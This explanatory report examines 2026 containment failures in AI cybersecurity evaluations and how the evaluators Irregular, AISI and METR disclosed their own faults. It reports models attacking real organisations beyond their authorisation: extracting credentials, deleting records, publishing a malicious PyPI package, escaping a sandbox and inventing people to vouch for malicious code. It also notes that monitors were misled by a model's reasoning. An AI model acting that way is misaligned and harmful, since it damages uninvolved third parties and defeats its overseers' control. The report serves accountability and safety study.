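# When AI evaluators report on failures of their own test systems

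## Who tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and how can a test fail?

Irregular is a security company that AI developers hire to find out, before they release a model, whether it can break into computer systems. It has models attack invented targets on simulated networks that should have no connection to the internet. In 2026 one of those networks turned out to be connected, and Semafor reported in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had compromised real organisations. Irregular then published *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which described what had gone wrong, how rarely it had happened and what the company had since changed. Irregular was therefore a main source of information about a fault in its own test network, and the developers whose models it had been testing were its customers.

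The same difficulty can arise for any evaluator, meaning any organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An evaluator typically controls much of the test environment: the machines, networks, prompts and monitoring within which a model runs. A containment failure occurs when a model acts on systems or people outside the intended test, whatever the cause. Outsiders learn of it mostly through an incident report, a published account of the number of cases, their causes, the harm and the remedies. The affected parties, whose systems or accounts the model acted on, may have nothing to add. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes failures that affected three organisations. The company managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed an intrusion.

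### What a dangerous-capability test measures

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could cause serious harm, either by helping a malicious user or by acting on its own. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI listed biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend) among the areas that outside organisations examine. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

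Many cybersecurity tests are capture-the-flag exercises, which human specialists also use for training. The tester gives the model a fictional scenario and hides a secret, the "flag", on another machine in the network. The model has to break in and retrieve it by any method it can find. One of Irregular's scenarios tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach sensitive data. The model had to survey the company's systems, find and use access keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection.

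A single run can take hundreds of steps. Before a release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other for comparison, with a turnaround of two or three days. No one can read all of the logs closely. Automatic monitoring is of limited help because, as Irregular pointed out, existing tools flag most of the attacks that the model is supposed to make in a hacking test, so an attack on a real company is easy to miss among them.

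Testers also remove some of the protections on public models. Developers usually run those models behind classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block misuse. If a model fails a hacking test with the classifiers on, the tester cannot tell whether it lacked the skill or the classifiers stopped it, so testers often switch them off. Some tests go further and use "helpful-only" versions, which answer any request, however harmful, but the models in the runs that Anthropic examined still had their safety training. With the classifiers off, preventing harm depends more on the test environment. Anthropic wrote that testing of this sort is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did.

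Internet access is the more disputed choice. Real attackers download tools and look things up, so a test on a sealed network may understate what a model could do for them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave this reason in its *Incident Report* for allowing models online during a test that went wrong in July 2026. Irregular also argues that some scenarios are less realistic without controlled access. But Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests was a matter of "basic control measures". This criticism applies most clearly to a network that the testers believed was sealed. When testers grant access deliberately, the issue is what controls go with it. AISI conceded that it had carried over a judgement about risk from earlier, weaker models, and it now requires staff to justify internet access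 case by case. According to Semafor's source, Irregular cut off access entirely until it had a new process for containing models.

### Who runs the tests

Commercial firms such as Irregular make their money from the companies whose models they test. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Irregular's clients, and says the firm raised $80 million in 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. Larger contractors, including Booz Allen, also sell evaluations (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). The developer both pays for the evaluation and supplies the model, which is not available elsewhere before release.

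What a hired tester may publish depends on its contract. The terms of Irregular's contracts with its customers are not public, but in 2025 OpenAI published sample clauses from its agreements with outside testers. These require a tester to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. They also count the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement as OpenAI's confidential information. A log of an unreleased model leaving its test environment would therefore be confidential, and the tester would need OpenAI's permission to publish it. OpenAI said that it reviews testers' publications to protect confidentiality and check facts, and that it never makes payment depend on results. Irregular waited to publish its August account until all the customers concerned had made their own public statements.

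A nonprofit that refuses developers' money still needs their cooperation. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, is funded mainly by donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and no gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free model access that the companies provide. AISI is among its listed funders, which matters here because AISI has said that it intends to have METR review the July failure.

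How freely METR can publish depends on the agreement it works under. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of an employee. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the following month, gave the terms of one such piece of work. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the findings depended on it. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying it could help other developers move faster.

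OpenAI made similar arrangements in November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one of them considers it essential to have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is an improvement on a contract whose terms are confidential, because readers at least learn that evidence is missing, though not what it would have shown. The access may also be narrower than advertised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

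Government institutes are publicly funded. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). It published its own incident report, which named the two developers whose models had acted outside their permitted limits. But AISI, too, depends on developers for access to advanced models, which it gets through voluntary agreements, according to Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside safety testing in general is also voluntary.

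Developers also have their own testing teams. When those teams run a test, the same company pays for it, controls the model and decides what to publish. In practice, in-house and outside testing overlap. The runs in which Anthropic's models reached real organisations were Anthropic's own evaluations, run in an environment provided by Irregular. Anthropic wrote the prompt, which ruled out internet access, but Irregular's machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Each organisation controlled part of the test and later published an account of it.

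### Misconfiguration, sandbox escape and out-of-scope action

The containment failures in the news in the summer of 2026 differed in what barrier the tester had put up and whether the model defeated it. Coverage tended to treat them as one story about escaping models.

A misconfiguration is a set-up error, such as an internet connection left open, that lets a model out of the test environment without having to break through any barrier. The Irregular cases were misconfigurations. The models were told they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems they reached as parts of the exercise. Testers routinely fill these exercises with realistic detail, so, as Anthropic argued, looking realistic was not a clear sign that a target was real.

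A sandbox is a computing environment closed off from everything around it. In a sandbox escape, the barrier is in place but a model gets past it. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed an escape from a sandbox that it ran itself. Its models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get from a part of the system without direct internet access to a machine that had it. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion independently.

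Finally, a model can act out of scope even when the network works exactly as the tester intended. AISI had deliberately left the internet open so that models could fetch tools, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The models exceeded their authorisation, which AISI had not fully specified. OpenAI (2026), whose model was responsible for two of the 19 actions, noted that nobody had told the models explicitly how they could and could not use the open internet. This was a containment failure because the actions affected people and organisations outside the test. AISI stressed, accurately, that no model had escaped its sandbox, but the sandbox was there to protect AISI's other systems.

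Reporters and commentators often blurred these differences. *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) called the misconfigurations escapes, although Irregular had expressly denied that they were. A legal commentary on Mondaq presented Anthropic's disclosure as proof, "three times over", of the lesson its writers had drawn from OpenAI's escape. Scientific American covered the AISI case under the headline *AI agents went rogue again*. A shared term does no harm if it leaves the cause open. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, used "containment failures" in that way for the OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI cases together.

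The remedy depends on the cause. Checking every network connection before a run would catch a misconfiguration but would not stop a model that can exploit an unknown flaw. Neither that check nor a defence against such exploits would help where the tester deliberately opened the connection and gave no rules for its use. ComplexDiscovery cited a law firm's warning that organisations which confuse the three causes could adopt the wrong fixes. A single incident can also have several causes. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the task prompt made the challenge appear impossible within the permitted bounds, which may have led the model to exceed them.

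The choice of category also affects who is blamed, since "misconfiguration" points to the people who set up the test and "escape" suggests a dangerous model. Anthropic was judging its own models when it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model to act as humans intend. The open connection supports that judgement, but Anthropic conceded that the distinction is not perfectly sharp, and one of its models kept attacking after recognising that the target was real.

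### Conflict of interest, self-review and separation of duties

Someone has a conflict of interest when they owe others an impartial judgement but stand to gain or lose from what they conclude. The stake can be money, reputation, future work or a personal tie. For example, Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face breach is married to someone who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said the appointment came after the investigation had ended.

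Self-review means judging work you are responsible for. Auditors recognise it as a threat to their independence, because people who check their own work may repeat the assumption that caused an error, and have a reason not to find one. METR (2026) reviewed its own work when it made an initial scan of its past evaluations and reported no evidence that any model had hacked a third party. Anthropic also reviewed its own work when it searched 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents. Anthropic's finding is easier to credit, because a company has little motive to invent a break-in by its own model, while a report of no evidence could also come from a search that wasn't thorough.

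Separation of duties means splitting a process among several parties so that none of them can both cause a failure and hide it. In an office, for example, one person approves payments and another checks them against the bank statement. In AI testing, the organisation that sets up the test environment would not be the only one to hold the logs or to report what they contain.

Proposed rules on evaluators' independence have focused on their ties to developers. In an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum called for evaluators working inside AI companies to be free of those companies' ownership and governance, do no other significant business with them, and accept no reward that depends on what they find. Anthropic set similar criteria, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing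 Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objected that the forum's longer guidelines cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. An evaluator could also meet all these conditions, and so be well placed to judge someone else's model, but still have a reason to play down a fault in its own network.

An evaluator's conflict of interest comes with its role, and a scrupulous evaluator has it as much as a careless one. Pointing out the conflict is therefore not an accusation of dishonesty. Some of the 2026 reports contain admissions that an organisation intent on hiding its failures would have left out. AISI acknowledged that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the organisations it reached had not detected.

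## What went wrong in the tests run by Irregular in 2026?

Models from four developers reached real organisations' systems from Irregular's test environment in 2026. The earliest known case happened in January, and the others with published dates happened between April and early July. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew that the test machines were connected to the internet until the last full week of July, when Anthropic reviewed its old test logs.

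### How Anthropic found the failure

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sandbox and into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had reached the internet during tests that should have been cut off from it. On July 23, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model reasoned and did in each run. It found signs in some of them that a model had reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By July 24, it had identified three incidents, which together involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

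Anthropic, the developer, found the failure by reviewing its own records. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection before this review, and the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything either. In one incident, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour, which limited the damage but did not alert Anthropic or Irregular to the fault in the test.

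There was plenty of time to notice the problem, since each run lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, according to the longer assessment Anthropic published in September. A monitor that stopped a run when the model first contacted a public address could have prevented most of those hours. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A company-wide security drive in the spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

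Anthropic suspended its own tests on July 23 but did not tell Irregular about the fault until July 27. If Irregular ran other customers' tests in the same environment between those dates, it did so without knowing about it.

### What Anthropic's models did

All the incidents began with capture-the-flag exercises. The prompts wrongly said that the model had no internet access, and they did not say which systems it was allowed to attack.

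In the case with the most serious impact that Anthropic identified in July, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real website's domain. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found that it could reach the real company, and attacked that instead. The model extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. The September assessment reported that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July account had not mentioned.

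Claude Mythos 5 created the malicious package. A document in the exercise told the fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, so the model published one under that name and waited for the target to install it. Instead, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic later concluded that all 15 systems probably belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. If so, the package did less harm than readers might assume from the number of systems, but only by luck, because anyone could have downloaded it while it was online.

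In the third incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it worked out that the machine it had compromised was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic found a fourth incident only in August. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not examined this incident as closely as the others, but its preliminary view is that it was no more severe.

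### What OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed

OpenAI learned of its incident from Irregular on July 29, two days after Anthropic had alerted Irregular, and published an account of it on August 4. One of OpenAI's models had attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. This looks like the same name collision as in Anthropic's first incident, and Irregular later confirmed that the case had involved several of its customers. Models from rival companies may therefore have attacked the same obscure website without any of the companies intending it.

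OpenAI relied on Irregular for much of its account. It cited Irregular's investigation for what the model had done with the credentials, and reported that Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, although the audit was still going on. OpenAI's assessment of the harm therefore came from the company whose own test environment had failed. Anthropic had at least reviewed the transcripts itself.

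Meta confirmed its case on August 5. A spokesperson, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses". Meta did not say which model was involved, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), but The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released in July. According to Meta's account in EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, the model took advantage of a security flaw during an evaluation in early July, which let it see information and alter the database behind a website. The company's security staff went through over 10,000 records of what the model had done.

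Without a timeline from Meta, outsiders cannot tell whether the company found the break-in itself or heard of it from Irregular. On August 7, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive asking for a time-stamped account of when and how the company first detected the activity, when it was in touch with Irregular, and when it told the affected organisations. She gave Meta until September 7 to answer.

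Google was the last of the four developers to confirm a breach, acknowledging in mid-September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular then said that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. Constantin's article dates all the incidents to May, but Anthropic's happened in January and Meta's in early July.

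Irregular said it informed "the relevant developers" in late July. That matches OpenAI's date, but it cannot be right for Anthropic, which was the one to inform Irregular. According to Constantin's headline, Irregular informed four labs, but "the relevant developers" may be meant to exclude Anthropic. For Meta and Google, the date comes from Irregular.

Irregular identified the other affected customers within four days of hearing from Anthropic, if its date is accurate. That suggests the evidence was already in searchable logs, but nobody had had a reason to look. The searches in late July still missed the January incident, which Anthropic found some weeks later.

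The same date also changes how Irregular's silence in August looks. At the start of that month, a reporter asked whether any other clients had been affected. According to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, a spokesperson replied that the investigation was ongoing and that the company could not "go into further details". By its own later statement, Irregular already knew about Google. A duty of confidentiality to a customer could explain why it did not answer. But Irregular's August 14 report said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", which is harder to explain because Google's confirmation was still about five weeks away.

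### How Anthropic's account changed

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had been told they were offline and their written reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. The company thought this was "arguably" a reasonable mistake. By August 31, it was describing a failure of operational security together with two alignment issues. The September assessment gave the evidence for that change and revised the count.

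The count had been too low because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent in July to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set in which models also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling files for METR's planned review, and found the January case in it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking and from the environments in which it trains its models. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

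Anthropic found the four incidents before it scanned the 481 million transcripts. Three came from the July review, and the fourth emerged because Anthropic was preparing to show its files to an outsider. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* wrongly presented the scan as the way the company found them, but was right that hardly any other developer could search on this scale. A small evaluator certainly couldn't, and a duty to report incidents is of limited use if the organisation that holds the logs lacks the resources to read them.

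A search in which one Claude model judges another also calls for some caution. When Anthropic tested a newer set of monitors on the old transcripts, the monitors missed what Mythos 5 had done. The model's written reasoning had led them to conclude that nothing it touched was real, so no one could be harmed. The large scan did find that incident again, but it is uncertain whether it would catch an equally persuasive model in an incident that nobody already knew about.

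The most telling evidence about the models' behaviour concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic took the outputs the model had seen during the incident and showed them one at a time, without context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1 per cent of its actions. It could evidently recognise the real internet, but hardly ever did so while working on its task.

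Anthropic also re-ran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, and varied what it could see. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model said that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. It stopped publishing the package by its original route only when it was told outright that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

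Anthropic concluded from this and other tests that its models had shown biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively to justify continuing) and recklessness (being willing to pursue the task even when it could do harm). It admitted that in July "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. The newer conclusions also have weaknesses, because other AI models graded most of the results and the re-runs started partway through, when the model might have just been continuing what it had already begun.

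Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated it as a permitted one, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model carried on attacking in most of the re-runs, so its original decision to stop, which the July account had treated as grounds for "cautious optimism", may have been chance. The same doubt applies to Google's case, in which the models halted once they recognised that they were breaking into a real website, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026).

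Newer models do better but still perform poorly. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two later models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply to the real world, because the copy really was a simulation.

Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But it no longer suggests that the open connection and the misleading prompt largely accounted for the models' conduct. This revision is easier to believe than the July version because it reflects worse on Anthropic's own products. However, it came more than a month later, after most of the press coverage.

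### Misunderstanding, misconfiguration or human oversight

Everyone involved agrees that the models should not have been online, but they have described why the models were online in ways that divide the blame differently.

In its July account, Anthropic attributed the open connection first to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", which spreads the fault over both companies, and later to a "misconfiguration", which points to whoever set up the machines. OpenAI wrote of a misconfiguration in the testing environment. (Constantin says OpenAI also used the word "misunderstanding", but the word does not appear in OpenAI's disclosure.) Meta's spokesperson said explicitly that the misconfiguration was Irregular's.

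An error in Irregular's set-up that its customers did not catch fits the evidence better than a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. Such a misunderstanding would not explain why models from three other developers also got online. OpenAI's models, like Anthropic's, had been told that they had no internet access. A misunderstanding is still plausible, since Irregular considers internet access necessary for some scenarios but not others, and a customer and its tester could easily understand a particular test differently. One of the remedies Irregular announced was a clearer process for agreeing each exercise's set-up with its customers.

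The customers had some responsibility for catching the problem. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped expose it sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. In August, Anthropic added that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself, which Irregular controlled for these tests.

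Irregular's August 14 report used the phrase "human oversight" to refer to the failure to notice that the invented company's name matched a real domain. That failure explains why several models attacked that particular site, but not how they could reach it. Neither the malicious package nor the scan of 9,000 targets depended on the name. In early August, an Irregular spokesperson had told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. That is a reasonable description of the open connection, but less so of what followed, because Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different exercises.

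Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, was more direct at a Bloomberg conference in London on November 3. He said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had corrected the problem the same day. He also mentioned time pressures, according to EconoTimes. His account implies that Irregular had a way to seal the network and did not use it, which makes a misunderstanding unlikely to have been the main cause.

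His phrase "the same day" presumably means the day Irregular learned of the problem, since Anthropic's models had been getting online since January. Developers who want results within days, before a release, are partly responsible for the time pressure he mentions. A tight deadline could well explain why someone forgot a setting once, but it explains less well why nobody at Irregular noticed the wrong setting during about half a year of tests on four developers' models.

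## What did evaluators' own incident reports say, and what did they leave out?

Irregular published its main public account of these failures on August 14, 2026. Two other evaluators wrote about their own mistakes that month. On August 4, AISI described how models had acted against real people and organisations during one of its tests, and on August 31, METR (2026) described two security incidents from the spring. Outside attackers caused both of METR's incidents, so they were not containment failures, but they show how much a nonprofit evaluator will admit about its own systems. A fourth account, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), came from an affected party, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. In October, agents targeted its website during an outside alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as humans intend. The events involved a company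 called Trajectory Labs.

In the table, the Epoch AI column covers only the events and their effects, which an affected party can establish from its own systems.

| | Irregular, August 14 | AISI, August 4 | METR, August 31 | Epoch AI, on the October events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | None; "a handful of cases" | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Two incidents | Three events |
| Dates of the failures | Not given | July 25 to 28 | March and May | October |
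| Models named | None | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None; no model under test was involved | – |
| Cause | Unintended internet access; an invented name that matched a real domain | Deliberate internet access with no rules for its use; faulty prompts in some runs; no live monitoring | Outside attackers; applications that METR had left exposed | – |
| Harm | Credentials extracted and a live database entered | Limited effects; no evidence of real-world harm | About $600,000 of model credits used; no sensitive data believed accessed | Website probed and staff impersonated; no private data accessed |
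| Notification | Affected parties told; no dates or numbers | GitHub, its users and other affected parties contacted | AI company concerned told of the credit theft | – |
| Prompts or transcripts | Neither released | Prompt released | Not applicable | – |
| Outside review | None promised | METR review intended, scope not settled | METR's paid security consultant took part | – |
| Remedies that can be checked | A white paper, with no date | Network limits, live monitoring and task checks; update in October | Specific measures, most of them visible only to METR | – |

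### How Irregular counted

Irregular never said how many times its tests had gone wrong. It wrote of "a few interactions" and "a handful of cases", and said that every public disclosure since July 30 concerned the same underlying issue and that the cases were "not materially separate incidents".

Treating the known cases as one problem makes sense for an engineer deciding what to repair, because they all depended on an open internet connection, but someone judging the damage needs to know how many organisations the models broke into. Anthropic also grouped its cases, treating four runs against the same company as one incident, but it gave the number of runs and kept different victims separate. Irregular merged different victims, exercises and developers without saying how many there were of each, so readers cannot recover the separate counts.

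The statement also covered less than it seemed to, because it described only *public* disclosures and Google had not made one by August 14. Irregular could therefore leave out Google's three breaches, which Irregular later said it already knew about, without writing anything false. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison, Google said the breaches had not warranted disclosure because Gemini did the companies no harm and stopped each time it identified the target as real. If Google had already decided in August to stay silent, Irregular may not have counted it among the "relevant customers" whose statements it was waiting for. Most readers would have taken that phrase to mean that every developer involved had now made a statement.

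Irregular traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", the exercise about a malicious employee, and examined no others. It explained that models had mistaken a real website for the invented company's, and that one of them had then moved on to a second site with a similar name and picked up credentials that someone had posted publicly. This explanation seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account, which traced all its incidents to evaluations built by the same partner but attributed the malicious package and the scan of about 9,000 targets to other exercises. Irregular discussed neither, although Anthropic had made both public two weeks earlier. It also attributed "most of the issues" it had discovered to internet controls, but did not say what caused the others.

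The developers eventually reported nine cases in total: four from Anthropic, three from Google and one each from OpenAI and Meta. The number of affected parties may differ, because models from several developers attacked the same website and the January case involved more than one organisation. Irregular hosted all these tests, so it is best placed to remove the duplicates and publish a total.

### A rate without a total

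Irregular gave only one figure for frequency, saying that incidents had occurred in "fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations". It did not publish the total number of advanced simulations. That rate would mean fewer than five incidents in 50,000 simulations, or fewer than 200 in two million. On volume, Irregular said only that testing a model before release typically takes "at least thousands" of simulations. Even with the total, readers could calculate only the maximum number of incidents.

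It is also unclear what Irregular counted as an incident. Anthropic's July figures could count as six runs, three incidents, or, if the cases are not materially separate, part of a single incident. "Advanced simulations" might mean everything Irregular runs or only the set of multi-stage exercises in which it found the problem. If each of the nine cases counts once, Irregular must have run more than 90,000 advanced simulations for its stated rate to be true. That is plausible for a company with several large customers, but that figure depends on a guess about how Irregular counts.

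Anthropic's July figures of 6 runs in 141,006 work out at about 1 in 23,500. This doesn't confirm Irregular's figure of less than 1 in 10,000, because the denominators differ. Anthropic counted the runs in its own cybersecurity evaluations that it had reviewed by late July, while Irregular counted advanced simulations, presumably for all its customers. If, for illustration, only 30,000 of Anthropic's runs had qualified as advanced, the same six runs would be 1 in 5,000, twice Irregular's ceiling. Anthropic's figure was also provisional, because its July search had missed a set of transcripts.

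A more useful rate would be the share of internet-connected runs in which a model attacked someone outside the test. Runs on a properly sealed network cannot produce such an attack, so including them makes the models look safer than they were. Neither company published that share.

Irregular mentioned the rate to explain why the attacks had been hard to find. That is reasonable, because anyone reading a sample of the logs would easily miss something so rare, which usually happened hundreds of steps into a run. But at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a company that ran 5,000 simulations for each new model would still expect an incident about once every two releases.

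### Irregular's critics

Irregular said its account was limited because its "deep audit" was still going on and because it had waited for its customers to make their own disclosures. Both are fair grounds for withholding details of a customer's unreleased model. But they don't explain why Irregular left out incidents that a customer had already published, or why it gave no dates for its own part in events beyond saying that it had fixed the fault before the first public disclosure.

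Three security specialists criticised Irregular's account in The Record's article *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, saw "a lot of marketing spin" in it. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, called it embarrassing and "full of excuses". Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, was unimpressed by Irregular's complaint that existing monitoring tools could not handle its logs. The Record added that the post contained nothing new. Irregular had partly conceded this, writing that most of its findings matched what its customers had already shared.

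Woodward's main objection was that several break-ins with a shared cause are still separate incidents, and he is right. He also accused Irregular of contradicting itself by describing one underlying issue and then "many different" incidents at multiple organisations. "Both cannot be true," he said. But both can be true, because Irregular's second statement was about internet access in testing generally, and AISI had by then disclosed a failure of its own unrelated to Irregular.

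Woodward made a similar argument about the invented company's name. Irregular had blamed human oversight for the match with a real domain, said that the domain was not widely known, and warned that new domains can appear after an exercise is designed. Woodward thought only one of these could be the actual cause. The first two are compatible, because a careless check is most likely to miss an obscure domain, and Irregular raised the third as a lesson for the future. But Woodward's practical point holds, since re-checking exercises for "new overlaps", as Irregular proposed, would have prevented this collision only if someone had registered the domain after Irregular chose the name. Irregular could have settled this by giving the year the domain was registered, without identifying the site.

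Irregular also reported "no evidence of a customer's systems being breached". Its customers are the developers, so the statement did not cover the organisations that the models had attacked. Anthropic had already reported that its model extracted credentials from one of those organisations and reached its database. Woodward judged the statement probably true as intended but potentially misleading in context, which seems fair, since a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that nobody had lost any data.

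The Record wrongly reported that Irregular had not said whether affected third parties knew about the attacks. Irregular had addressed this twice, writing at one point that it had "ensured that the affected parties were notified". It did not say who notified them, when, or how many there were. Its statement would be true even if the developers had sent every message and no one had replied.

On monitoring, Irregular described manual review as insufficient "though still necessary", so The Record made a weak point when it suggested that Irregular might be contradicting itself by promising more of it. Elze raised a more serious objection, that telling permitted attacks from forbidden ones was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". Irregular compared the task to finding a needle in a "highly suspicious haystack", which is a good description when a test permits internet access.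 But on a network that should be sealed, any traffic to a public address is a fault, whatever its purpose, so an alarm for it does not have to distinguish one kind of attack from another.

Woodward also complained that the post gave no dates, named no one responsible for the remedies and set no criteria for verifying them, and that outside readers could not falsify anything in it. The last point was nearly true in August. Since then, Google's confirmation has shown that not all the developers involved had spoken when Irregular published, and Anthropic's account conflicts with the claim about a single scenario. Both pieces of evidence came from customers, and Irregular had published nothing that would have let readers check either point.

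### The AI Security Institute's account

AISI published most of the kinds of figures that Irregular withheld. It had been running seven models on two simulated networks to compare the networks, and the models took 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it when a human objected.

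AISI also gave the number of runs for both models, so readers can calculate rates that it did not state. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs. The other nine affected runs must have been among Mythos 5's 43, a rate of about one in five. The remaining five models had 44 runs between them and no unsanctioned actions. These comparisons are rough because some runs had a faulty prompt and the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Irregular did not publish enough for outsiders to make even rough comparisons like these.

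AISI acknowledged several of its own mistakes, including routinely granting internet access and not monitoring the tests live. It added that the faulty prompts did not fully explain the behaviour, since models had also misbehaved when given correct instructions. Willison was most surprised that AISI had not limited the agents' connection to the outside world. Given that and the missing safety filters, the attacks did not surprise him.

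AISI released its exact prompt, so outsiders can form their own view of the cause. Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had not released theirs. After reading AISI's, he concluded that the models had found loopholes and had not broken any rules. That is a fair reading of the prompt, which did not forbid them to use the internet against outsiders or to deceive people. But GitHub, the software platform they used, confirmed that some of the activity violated its terms. One of Schneier's readers noted that the prompt also told the model not to give up if its first approach failed. Such an instruction is normal in a hacking exercise, but it matters to anyone judging how far the persistence came from the model. Anthropic and OpenAI only summarised what their models had been told, so readers can't tell whether they included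 a similar instruction.

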